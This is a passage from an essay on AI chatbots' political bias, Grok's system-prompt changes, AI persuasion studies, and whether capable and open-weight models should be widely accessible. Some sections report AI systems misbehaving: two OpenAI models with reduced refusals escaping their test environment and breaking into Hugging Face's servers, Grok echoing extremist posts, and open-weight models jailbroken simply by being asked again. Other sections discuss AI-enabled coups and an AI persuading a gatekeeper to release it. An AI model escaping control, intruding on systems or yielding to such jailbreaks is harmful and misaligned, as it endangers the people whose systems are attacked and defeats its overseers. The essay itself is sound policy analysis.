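The authority put the bias down to the way chatbots work and did not think it was deliberate, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. These errors might partly cancel on a left-right scale, but the parties in between would lose votes to both sides. The authority tested the chatbots' answers rather than voters' behaviour, so its study does not show that anybody voted differently.

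Factual mistakes can add up in the same way. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) describes a non-profit's test of seven chatbots before the American midterm elections. In October, 13.9% of their answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. An assistant can repeat such a mistake to anyone in the district who asks, so it could mislead more people than a neighbour who misremembers a deadline.

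Anthropic objected that the testers had collected some answers through its API, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared the API with the web version and found similar results.

### How Grok's instructions changed

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, also replies to posts on his social network, X. Like other assistants, it receives a system prompt, written instructions that the provider attaches to conversations. Retraining a model is slow and expensive, but a provider can change a system prompt in minutes and alter the answers that all its users get.

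At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt for Grok's replies on X to make it give a specific response on a political topic. xAI called the change unauthorised in a statement reprinted by VentureBeat. Grok began mentioning "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and got a similar reply, according to Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa’s racial* (2025).

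Golbeck thought someone had hard-coded the response and made it appear far more often than intended. If she was right, that mistake exposed the change. If the instruction had affected only questions about South Africa, the responses would have looked like Grok's usual answers, and people might have taken much longer to notice the change.

The replies stopped within a few hours and many were deleted, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Nearly two days after the change, xAI said its review process had been bypassed and promised stricter checks, round-the-clock monitoring and public copies of its system prompts. It had given a similar explanation three months earlier. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that a co-founder had blamed an employee for an unapproved change that stopped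 Grok from giving answers that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. By xAI's account, one employee was able to change the answers for everyone, whereas an oracle team would have needed a nine-tenths vote to ask a single question.

In an approved update over the first weekend of July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Grok then told a user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental". On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness that day and suspended Grok's replies.

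xAI later gave a different cause. In the statement quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company blamed a software update late on 7 July that had accidentally brought back old instructions. They were live for 16 hours. Through experiments with different versions of the instructions, xAI identified three lines as responsible. One described Grok as unafraid to offend people who are politically correct, and the other two told it to reflect the tone of the post and to reply like a human. Together, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts instead of refusing to join in. The weekend instruction was also live when the trouble started, so both may have contributed.

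A published prompt helps outsiders check an AI system only if the system is actually using it, but xAI said its system had unexpectedly picked up outdated instructions.

The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political* describes a change that was harder to notice than these incidents. The New York Times found it by putting 41 political questions to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the mid-May prompt, but named the left under the 6 July prompt.

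By 11 July, xAI's updates to Grok's instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to the Times, as quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without these instructions, gave more neutral answers. The comparison is good evidence that a few sentences of instructions can tilt an assistant's politics, though imprecisely.

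Some of the changes followed complaints from Musk. He promised to "fix that by morning" after Grok's answer to what most threatened Western civilisation was misinformation and disinformation. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, a subject on which Musk has campaigned.

Grok also picked up Musk's opinions without anyone at xAI telling it to. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt again to stop this.

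In March 2026, xAI promoted Grok 4.20 as the only "non-woke" AI (Miller, 2026, *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*). Musk shared screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes. Grok 4.20 was a new model rather than a known change of instructions, and a few screenshots picked by Musk are weak evidence of how it usually answers. When a provider advertises a slant, users can at least allow for it.

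### How persuasive an assistant can be

A slanted answer matters only if it changes what people think. The strongest measurement of this so far comes from four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

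The toughest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, were paid to research them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people 8.3 points further than the control conversations did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

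The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of a human's messages, it made about 12, its persuasive effect fell by roughly 30%, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. This suggests that the short answers proposed for oracles would weaken persuasion without preventing it. Participants were also poor at telling true claims from false ones, and the false claims were about as persuasive as the true ones.

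These results make it easier to believe that a superintelligence could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, although agreeing more with a policy is a much smaller step than releasing a dangerous machine. They are weaker evidence about everyday use. The experimenters told the models to persuade and gave them a strategy that had worked in earlier research, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about rent control has not told it to change their mind. The participants were also paid, and half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more.

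The effect also faded, dropping from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people surveyed again five to ten months later. But users of a public assistant may return to it every day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply such systems could gain power even if everyone had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit automated campaign messaging but allow ordinary questions about candidates and promise neutral answers. That promise is therefore the main safeguard against a slant in the provider's own model.

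### Whether the public would notice

Public use could be the safer arrangement. Millions of people can compare an assistant's answers, complain about them and switch to a competitor, while only a few operators would see a secret oracle's slant. Those operators might be advising a government, so even a small slant could affect a whole country without outsiders being able to object.

The Grok incidents partly support this argument, since users noticed the strange replies within hours. But those replies appeared publicly on a social network. People normally use ChatGPT and Claude in private conversations, and even Grok's answers have become less visible. In March 2026 xAI stopped letting people without a paid subscription summon Grok in posts on X, according to Futurism's *Elon Musk Just Made a Small Change That Speaks Volumes About His*.

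Private answers are also hard to compare because the same question produces different wording each time, and an assistant may adapt its answer to what it remembers about the user. Researchers at Princeton measured the effect of memory just before the midterms, with 160 ChatGPT users in five states. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), each participant's account received the same questions four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers for partisan slant.

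Memory moved ChatGPT's answers slightly towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources.

Because Democrats' and Republicans' answers moved in opposite directions, much of this effect would cancel out in an election, though it could still push the two sides further apart. The effect also weakens public scrutiny, because people are less likely to complain about an answer that suits them, and two friends who get different answers can't tell whether the cause is memory, chance or a change that affects everyone.

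Audits can detect changes that users would miss. Suppose an update moved every answer by 0.1 standard deviations in the same direction. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 1,570 independent answers from before the update and as many from after it. No ordinary user would collect that many, but a research group with suitable software could.

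The Princeton group repeated its test with 167 users about a week after the election. Before the election, 78% of ChatGPT's answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a source of official voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Afterwards none did, according to CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026). ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, and most of those candidates were Democrats. The group had changed its questions to ask whom users should have voted for, which may explain some of the difference. Both sets of results are preliminary.

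Many auditors use the API because it is quicker, so they may miss the memory and other features of the product that people use. The Princeton group avoided this by working through users' own accounts, but it used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to rate the answers, and those models could share the answers' slant.

Providers' own figures need more caution. OpenAI told Fox News that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. At mid-2025 volume, that would allow up to 250,000 biased responses a day. Most messages have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers must be higher. A test of individual responses can also miss a small shift in the average, which is the kind of bias that matters most with so many users.

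Someone also has to decide what counts as neutral. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission responded to allegations of political bias in AI systems by asking for comments on a proposed policy statement, according to *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (PYMNTS, 2026). If a government imposed one definition on every provider, any error in it would affect all their assistants, and users could no longer avoid it by switching providers.

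Public access makes independent audits possible, because a researcher can open an account and ask the same questions as everyone else, which outsiders could not do with a secret oracle. The argument for public scrutiny is therefore stronger for organised testing than for users comparing notes. But audits take time. FlowingData wrote about the Times' analysis of Grok on 3 September 2025, nearly eight weeks after the July changes, and xAI had already changed the prompt again by then.

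## The case for wide access, and the limit set by open-weight models

Besides allowing independent audits, open access prevents a small group from having a powerful answerer to itself, which is the main political argument for it. The argument has three steps:

1. A powerful answerer gives its users an advantage over people without one.
2. If only a few people have that advantage, they can use it against everyone else.
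3. Access should therefore be spread widely.

Step 1 is true of almost any question-answering AI worth building. A tenant in a dispute with a large landlord does better with good legal advice, and worse if only the landlord has it. In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom worried about what an oracle's owners might do with the advantage of sole access.

Step 2 depends on what people could do with advanced AI that they could not do alone. A coup has usually needed many accomplices, and soldiers and officials could stop it if enough of them refused to help. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could do much of the accomplices' work, and they treat exclusive access to the most capable systems as one of the main risks. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* describes one of their scenarios. If armies come to depend on autonomous weapons, a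 group with far better hacking ability than anyone else could disable some and take control of others at the same time.

The group might work for the developer. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use models internally before release, describes a hypothetical case in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. Without effective oversight, they begin to use it to gain power for themselves. They are like an oracle's operators, except that nobody votes on their questions and no colleague reads the log.

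A temporary lead could also become permanent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a leading country or company might buy up scarce minerals and sites for power stations, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or shape regulation in its own favour. Growth alone could widen the gap if it kept speeding up. Suppose two groups follow the same growth curve, one a year ahead. If both double every year, the leader stays twice as large. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, the leader goes from twice as large to more than four times as large in nine months.

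Nobody has yet seized a country this way. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is a poor example of the danger, because the 50 or so partners included competing companies that would have had trouble conspiring. The developer's own staff are a better example, because they can use a model before any partner does.

Step 3 does not follow from the other two alone. To stop anyone from having an exclusive lead, it may be enough to give access to several institutions that distrust one another, such as rival companies, courts, legislatures and independent auditors. Adding a billion members of the public does little more to prevent a coup. The argument for including them also depends on the claims that whoever chose the institutions might choose only friends, and that ordinary people would lose a great deal by being left out.

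### What vetting withholds

Vetting works best for people who belong to a recognised organisation and know in advance what they will need. A volunteer who maintains a small program may have no employer to vouch for them. A hospital may not think of applying until somebody breaks into its network.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, had this problem in July 2026 after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, broke into its servers. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals so that it could test their hacking ability, and they escaped from the test environment. According to Exame's *Como um modelo de IA chinês salvou a Hugging Face* (2026), the intrusion left more than 17,000 records for the company to analyse. Its staff first tried leading American models, which blocked the work. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* quotes Yacine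 Jernite, the company's head of machine learning, as saying the safeguards "couldn't determine that we were trying to defend versus attacking".

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines and contained the attack. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the trusted access programme only afterwards, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. A less prominent victim might have waited longer for approval.

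The case shows that vetting can fail defenders, but not that everyone needs an unrestricted model. If OpenAI had approved Hugging Face beforehand, Hugging Face might not have needed GLM-5.2. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst quoted by CNA, drew this conclusion and recommended giving different users different capabilities instead of removing safeguards. But running the model locally also kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside Hugging Face, which approval would not have done. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready before an incident, though it has a business interest in that advice.

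### Arming attackers as well as defenders

Wider access also gives capable AI to people with bad intentions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that one individual could cause a catastrophe by releasing a capable AI agent without safeguards. Giving rivals equally good systems protects people against someone who wants to rule them, because the rivals can resist. It helps less against someone who only wants to destroy things and does not care about retaliation. In that case, protection depends on whether defence is easier than attack.

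The evidence from software is mixed. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview 18 recent security patches for Firefox, and the model built working exploits from eight of them without human help. It also used 21 patches to the core of Windows to build eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Each patch reveals the flaw it fixes, so anyone who has not installed the patch is exposed.

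Defenders have gained from the same model. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Until then, Mozilla had thought it unrealistic to eliminate exploitable flaws and had aimed to make exploits very expensive. It now thinks defenders have a chance to win "decisively", according to *The zero-days are numbered* (2026).

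Most defenders cannot act as quickly as Mozilla. Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI told The Next Web that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot (*Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Giving both the same model would therefore probably help the gang more, at least at first.

Even when an assistant is open to everyone, some people have better access than others. Approved customers get fewer refusals, and the developer's staff may have a newer model. In the Hugging Face incident, models with reduced refusals carried out the attack from inside OpenAI's own test, while the victim had only the screened versions. A few insiders can therefore have the exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, even if a billion people can use the public assistant.

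### When an approved customer rejects the limits

Tiered access depends on vetted customers accepting the provider's rules, but a customer may later reject them. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September, it insisted on permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave this account in a court filing described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons.

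In late February 2026, defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that if it refused, the department might use the Defense Production Act, which covers goods essential to national security, or declare the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the supply chain designation. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the department then sent two letters, each relying on a different statute, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

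Courts have disagreed about the result. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled largely for Anthropic. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, she found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism and given it no chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic had no hidden access to models already running in national security systems, which weakened the claim that it might sabotage them. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes the ruling at length.

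On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute by two votes to one. Anthropic had acknowledged that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the majority thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to block work the department considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's good intentions but considered them irrelevant under this statute. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and can stop contractors from using it in defence work.

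Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. On 18 November the government opposed a rehearing by the full court, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

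The department would pass any identity check, so the dispute was about who has the final say over use. Elected governments answer to voters and courts, which is a good reason not to let a private company decide what an army may do. But the two uses Anthropic refused are also among the most helpful to a government that wants to control its own citizens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a dictator who suppresses uprisings with drones and robots that follow every order. A provider that waives its limits for any government has no protection against that misuse, though keeping them may mean losing the customer.

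An AI company that loses a customer by refusing a use may not prevent that use. Judge Lin noted that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so another company could agree to what Anthropic had refused. This is why the sixth condition for question restriction requires that no equally good answerer be available without the restriction.

### Why published weights cannot be screened

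An open-weight model makes the sixth condition hardest to meet, because people can use it without any provider's agreement. Anyone who has downloaded the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, can run it on a private machine, where the developer cannot see the questions. The user can choose not to run classifiers, and there is no account for the developer to ban.

Open-weight models come with the refusals they learned in training, but users can often remove these with further training, and sometimes they don't need to. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro, it occasionally refused a hacking task but complied when asked a few more times. In June 2026, hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026).

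Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model after finding a dangerous flaw in its safeguards. Anthropic shut down Claude Fable 5 within hours of receiving the government's order. If it had published the weights, copies would have remained on other people's computers despite the order.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

Restricting access still works for abilities that only closed models have. Researchers measure how long these abilities stay exclusive by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then comparing their release dates.

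The UK AI Security Institute measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models at hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The Institute also tested the models on a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old model that had not been among the best at hacking, so it was more than seven months behind on this test.

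| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Hacking | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
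| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The general figure for 2026 comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index. The October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and are for the best open-weight model at each date. By October 2026, that was GLM-5.3. The Lyptus estimate comes from The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*.

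The Institute found that the gap in hacking had narrowed since 2025, but Epoch's latest figure is at the upper end of the Institute's range. The two used different tests, so Epoch's figure does not show that the gap has widened again. But it does make it harder to assume that the gap will shrink steadily towards zero, and the general gap has also stayed at three or four months for about a year.

The real gap may be longer. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests may understate it by almost a factor of two, based on a comparison with private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have seen. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 probably had the best hacking ability of any open-weight model at its release but was still significantly weaker than the best closed American models. However, the Institute did little to get the best performance out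 of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

All these estimates describe existing models. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the Institute had seen, and the Institute warned that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match these two as quickly. The results also do not apply to biology, which the Institute did not test.

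Open-weight models lag in ability, but their lower price makes them more attractive to attackers. The Institute estimates that one long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus, which partly compensates for a lower chance of success on each attempt.

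### What a few months are worth

If an equally capable open-weight model is released six months after a closed one, restricting the closed model delays wide access to those capabilities by at most six months. The value of that delay depends on how many weaknesses people fix during it.

Suppose a restricted model finds 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and each month users get protection against 30% of those that remain. If attackers get an equally good open-weight model after six months, about 118 flaws will be left to exploit, compared with 240 if they get it after four. But if users get protection against only 5% a month, about 735 will be left even after six months. In this example, faster repair makes far more difference than two extra months of restriction.

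Finding flaws now takes little of that time. In an earlier collaboration with Mozilla, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to find 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks. Getting fixes to users is slower, and the fixes can help attackers, because Firefox's code is public and anyone can read a fix before users receive it. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The software writer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks cheap open-weight models mean that Daybreak and Project Glasswing are running out of time, and that deploying fixes is now the hard part.

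Restriction helps much less against a danger that nobody can fix. Suppose a model could guide beginners through making a particular biological weapon, and free access to it would cause 900 expected deaths a year. Restricting it for the six months before an equally capable open-weight model appeared would prevent about 450 deaths. After that, free access to the open-weight model would cause 900 expected deaths a year, however reliably the closed model refused to help. Governments could use the six months to stockpile vaccines or improve the screening of laboratory orders, but these measures are slow and would not protect everyone.

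Delay can still help more than once, because each new closed model starts a new period of restriction. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking task AI models can complete had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open-weight models lag closed ones by the same 5.7 months. On those figures, people with only open-weight models can always do tasks about half as long as the best closed models can. That lasting disadvantage helps defenders in a continuing contest such as software security. It helps much less against a weapon that becomes possible once models reach a certain level of capability, since open-weight models will reach that level too.

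### The argument for publishing weights

Supporters of open release also see a benefit in this catching up, because it limits both how long a provider can restrict an ability and how long a few people can have it to themselves. If open-weight models are never more than several months behind, a company or government has only those months to exploit an exclusive lead. That might still be enough time if growth sped up as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes.

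The Institute lists practical benefits as well. People can adapt an open-weight model to their own work, study its internals for safety research and run it without sending private data to anyone. They can also rely on it to stay the same. Fable 5's users lost their assistant in an evening because of a government order, and Grok's answers changed whenever xAI changed its instructions. Neither can happen to somebody who runs a model on their own machine, although that person has to notice and fix the model's faults alone.

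Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that all defenders need powerful unrestricted models, "not just a few selected ones". The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, in CNA, argues more narrowly that rules put legitimate defenders at a disadvantage if they restrict them while attackers use capable open-weight models. His argument is persuasive for abilities that open-weight models already have, since refusing a defender then protects hardly anyone. It does not justify publishing an ability that attackers cannot yet get elsewhere. Papadatos thinks developers should not publish the weights of models with dangerous capabilities, partly because he expects attackers to adapt first.

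Publishing weights also spreads power less evenly than its supporters sometimes suggest. Anyone may download the model, but a government with a data centre can run thousands of copies while a student runs one slowly, if at all. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware trailed the best models by a year or less, so the student gets the same capability, but later than an organisation with money.

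Z.ai tried a compromise with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the model's hacking scores but released its weights only after two weeks of testing with vetted security partners. Two weeks is enough to find some flaws but probably not to get fixes installed on most people's machines. Z.ai chose the delay itself, and American officials had little say in it. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models reportedly did not cover open-weight ones at the time, and Z.ai, as a Chinese developer, could have ignored it anyway.
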